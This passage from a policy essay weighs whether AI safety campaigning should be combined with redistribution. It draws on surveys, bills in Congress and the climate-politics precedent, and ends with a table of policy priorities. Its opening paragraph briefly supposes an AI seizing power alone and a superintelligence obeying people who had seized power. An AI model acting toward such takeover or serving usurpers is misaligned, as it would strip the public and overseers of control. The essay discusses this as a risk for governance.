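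The case for limiting leaders early is even stronger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people could probably seize power with AI's help before AI could do so alone, because those people might already control a government or company. A later superintelligence could not undo this if it obeyed the people who had seized power. Terms of office also last for years, so the leaders who will govern superintelligence may be elected long before it arrives.

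The tests work less well as a strict rule. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay about research priorities, reasons that if there is a 50% chance that AI will later do a vast amount of work on a problem, present work on it loses about half its expected value, and at 90% about nine-tenths. An important reform may still be worth starting now even if AI will probably help with it later. The essay itself recommends working out which checks on power AI will weaken, so that people can repair them in time.

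MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that societies spend more on safety as incomes rise, since richer people will pay more to protect their lives. If nearly all the gains from AI went to a few owners, most voters would not become richer and this effect would be weaker. This may be another link between welfare and safety, but the evidence they cite is about national income, not redistribution.

If a reform passes one of these tests, delaying it would do some harm, which people should weigh against the harm of diverting time and money from AI controls. Passing does not make the reform necessary for safety.

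### Would redistribution cost safety its allies?

One such drawback is political. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* gives the hypothetical example of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit the Earth but spends her spare time campaigning about housing, which leads people to doubt that the asteroid is an emergency. The essay argues that climate campaigners made the same mistake and helped turn a universal danger into a dispute between left and right. It says that AI safety needs politics, including licences and treaties, but that campaigners should stay silent on unrelated subjects such as immigration. Unemployment caused by AI is a harder case because it comes from the same technology.

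Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, worries that a broad popular movement would lose its central purpose. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports his view that the most popular measures, such as bans on data centres, may be poor policy and could draw attention away from existential risk. In *The Flood*, his alternative to such a movement is political money that reaches candidates across the spectrum and keeps AI legislation out of partisan conflict.

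Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing supporters for the campaign group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whoever organises. He argues in *Transformer* that safety campaigners cannot match the industry's money without allies who care about jobs, surveillance or data centres. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, is mainly concerned about extinction, but he too wants to start with people's present worries.

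*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found broad support for regulating AI. Neither political ideology nor trust in government made a significant difference to that support. Safety rules may therefore already appeal to conservatives and to people who distrust the state, and a dispute over taxes could drive these people away. The result is also evidence against the claim that people must trust their government before they will accept controls on AI.

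But people may support a rule without doing anything to get it passed. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act, the lowest of any harm. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, had drawn about 300 people to its largest protest by February 2026. Although stated willingness to act is not the same as action, both figures suggest that support for safety alone is widespread but weak.

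The record in Congress does not settle the dispute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposal to discourage states from regulating AI. The parties united without any promise of redistribution. However, the vote only blocked a measure, and senators could support the removal to protect state laws on children or copyright. A bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to require federal testing of AI has not become law.

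Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez combined safety and redistribution in a bill to halt the construction of large AI data centres. Congress could end the halt only by passing several kinds of law, including one requiring the government to review AI products before release and one ensuring that workers share in the economic gains, according to Roll Call's *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts* (2026). Fortune reported in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. By June the House version had nine co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

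A change in the description of this bill fits Leicht's fear. Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in its March announcement, included threats to "the future of humanity" among the harms that safeguards should prevent. In the corresponding passage about the House version, Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office refers instead to "long-term economic and social stability". This is only a difference between two summaries and may have no legal effect, but it shows how easily a broad coalition can describe its purpose without mentioning catastrophe.

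Sanders has also proposed a fund that would combine payments to the public with control over AI companies. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies would transfer half their stock to the public. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and pay each American more than $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block harmful decisions, but the president would nominate its members. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* notes that the public would depend on the companies' success and that the bill faces "a tall order to pass".

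US climate legislation suggests that a joint programme can win a majority but later lose some of its gains. A bill to limit emissions passed the House in 2009 but not the Senate. In 2022, Democrats combined subsidies for clean energy with cheaper medicines and passed the package without any Republican votes. Republicans cut back many of the energy subsidies in 2025. If one party passed an AI safety rule this way, the other might later weaken it too.

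Senate procedure is another reason to use separate bills. Budget legislation can raise taxes and increase benefits with a simple majority, but it generally cannot include rules that affect the budget only incidentally, such as compulsory model tests, which would normally need 60 votes. The same coalition could campaign for both bills without delaying either until the other passes.

In *The current AI strategic landscape*, an equality campaigner fears that a split between left and right is almost inevitable. The campaigner writes that popular struggles against governments and corporations are slow at best, and that there may not be enough time for one over AI.

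### What should come first?

The positions put the same measures in different orders.

| Position | First | Next | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-first | Secure weights and chips, and test models | Strengthen hospitals, power grids and other defences | Redistribute gains and reform wider institutions |
| Social-foundations | Make those in control accountable and protect incomes | Introduce stricter controls with public consent | Give international bodies stronger powers |
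| In between | Control the most dangerous models and limit leaders' use of AI | Strengthen defences and make benefits rise automatically | Decide how to divide long-term wealth |

Supporters of control and supporters of social foundations agree most about examining AI companies. The first group needs skilled testers who can enter a laboratory, question its staff and report what they find. The second wants the same testers because they would give the public a reason to trust the results. Both can also support legal protection for engineers who report dangers, better security for hospitals and rules against using AI to seize power, and all of these steps, including the testing, can begin before public trust rises.

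Replacing the old computer systems that pay unemployment benefits is another early step that neither side has much reason to oppose. They would disagree if Congress had the votes for compulsory tests of AI models but not for wage insurance. A supporter of the control-first view would vote for the tests at once. Someone who considered income protection a condition of safety might still vote for them, but would not call the transition safe until Congress had passed wage insurance too.
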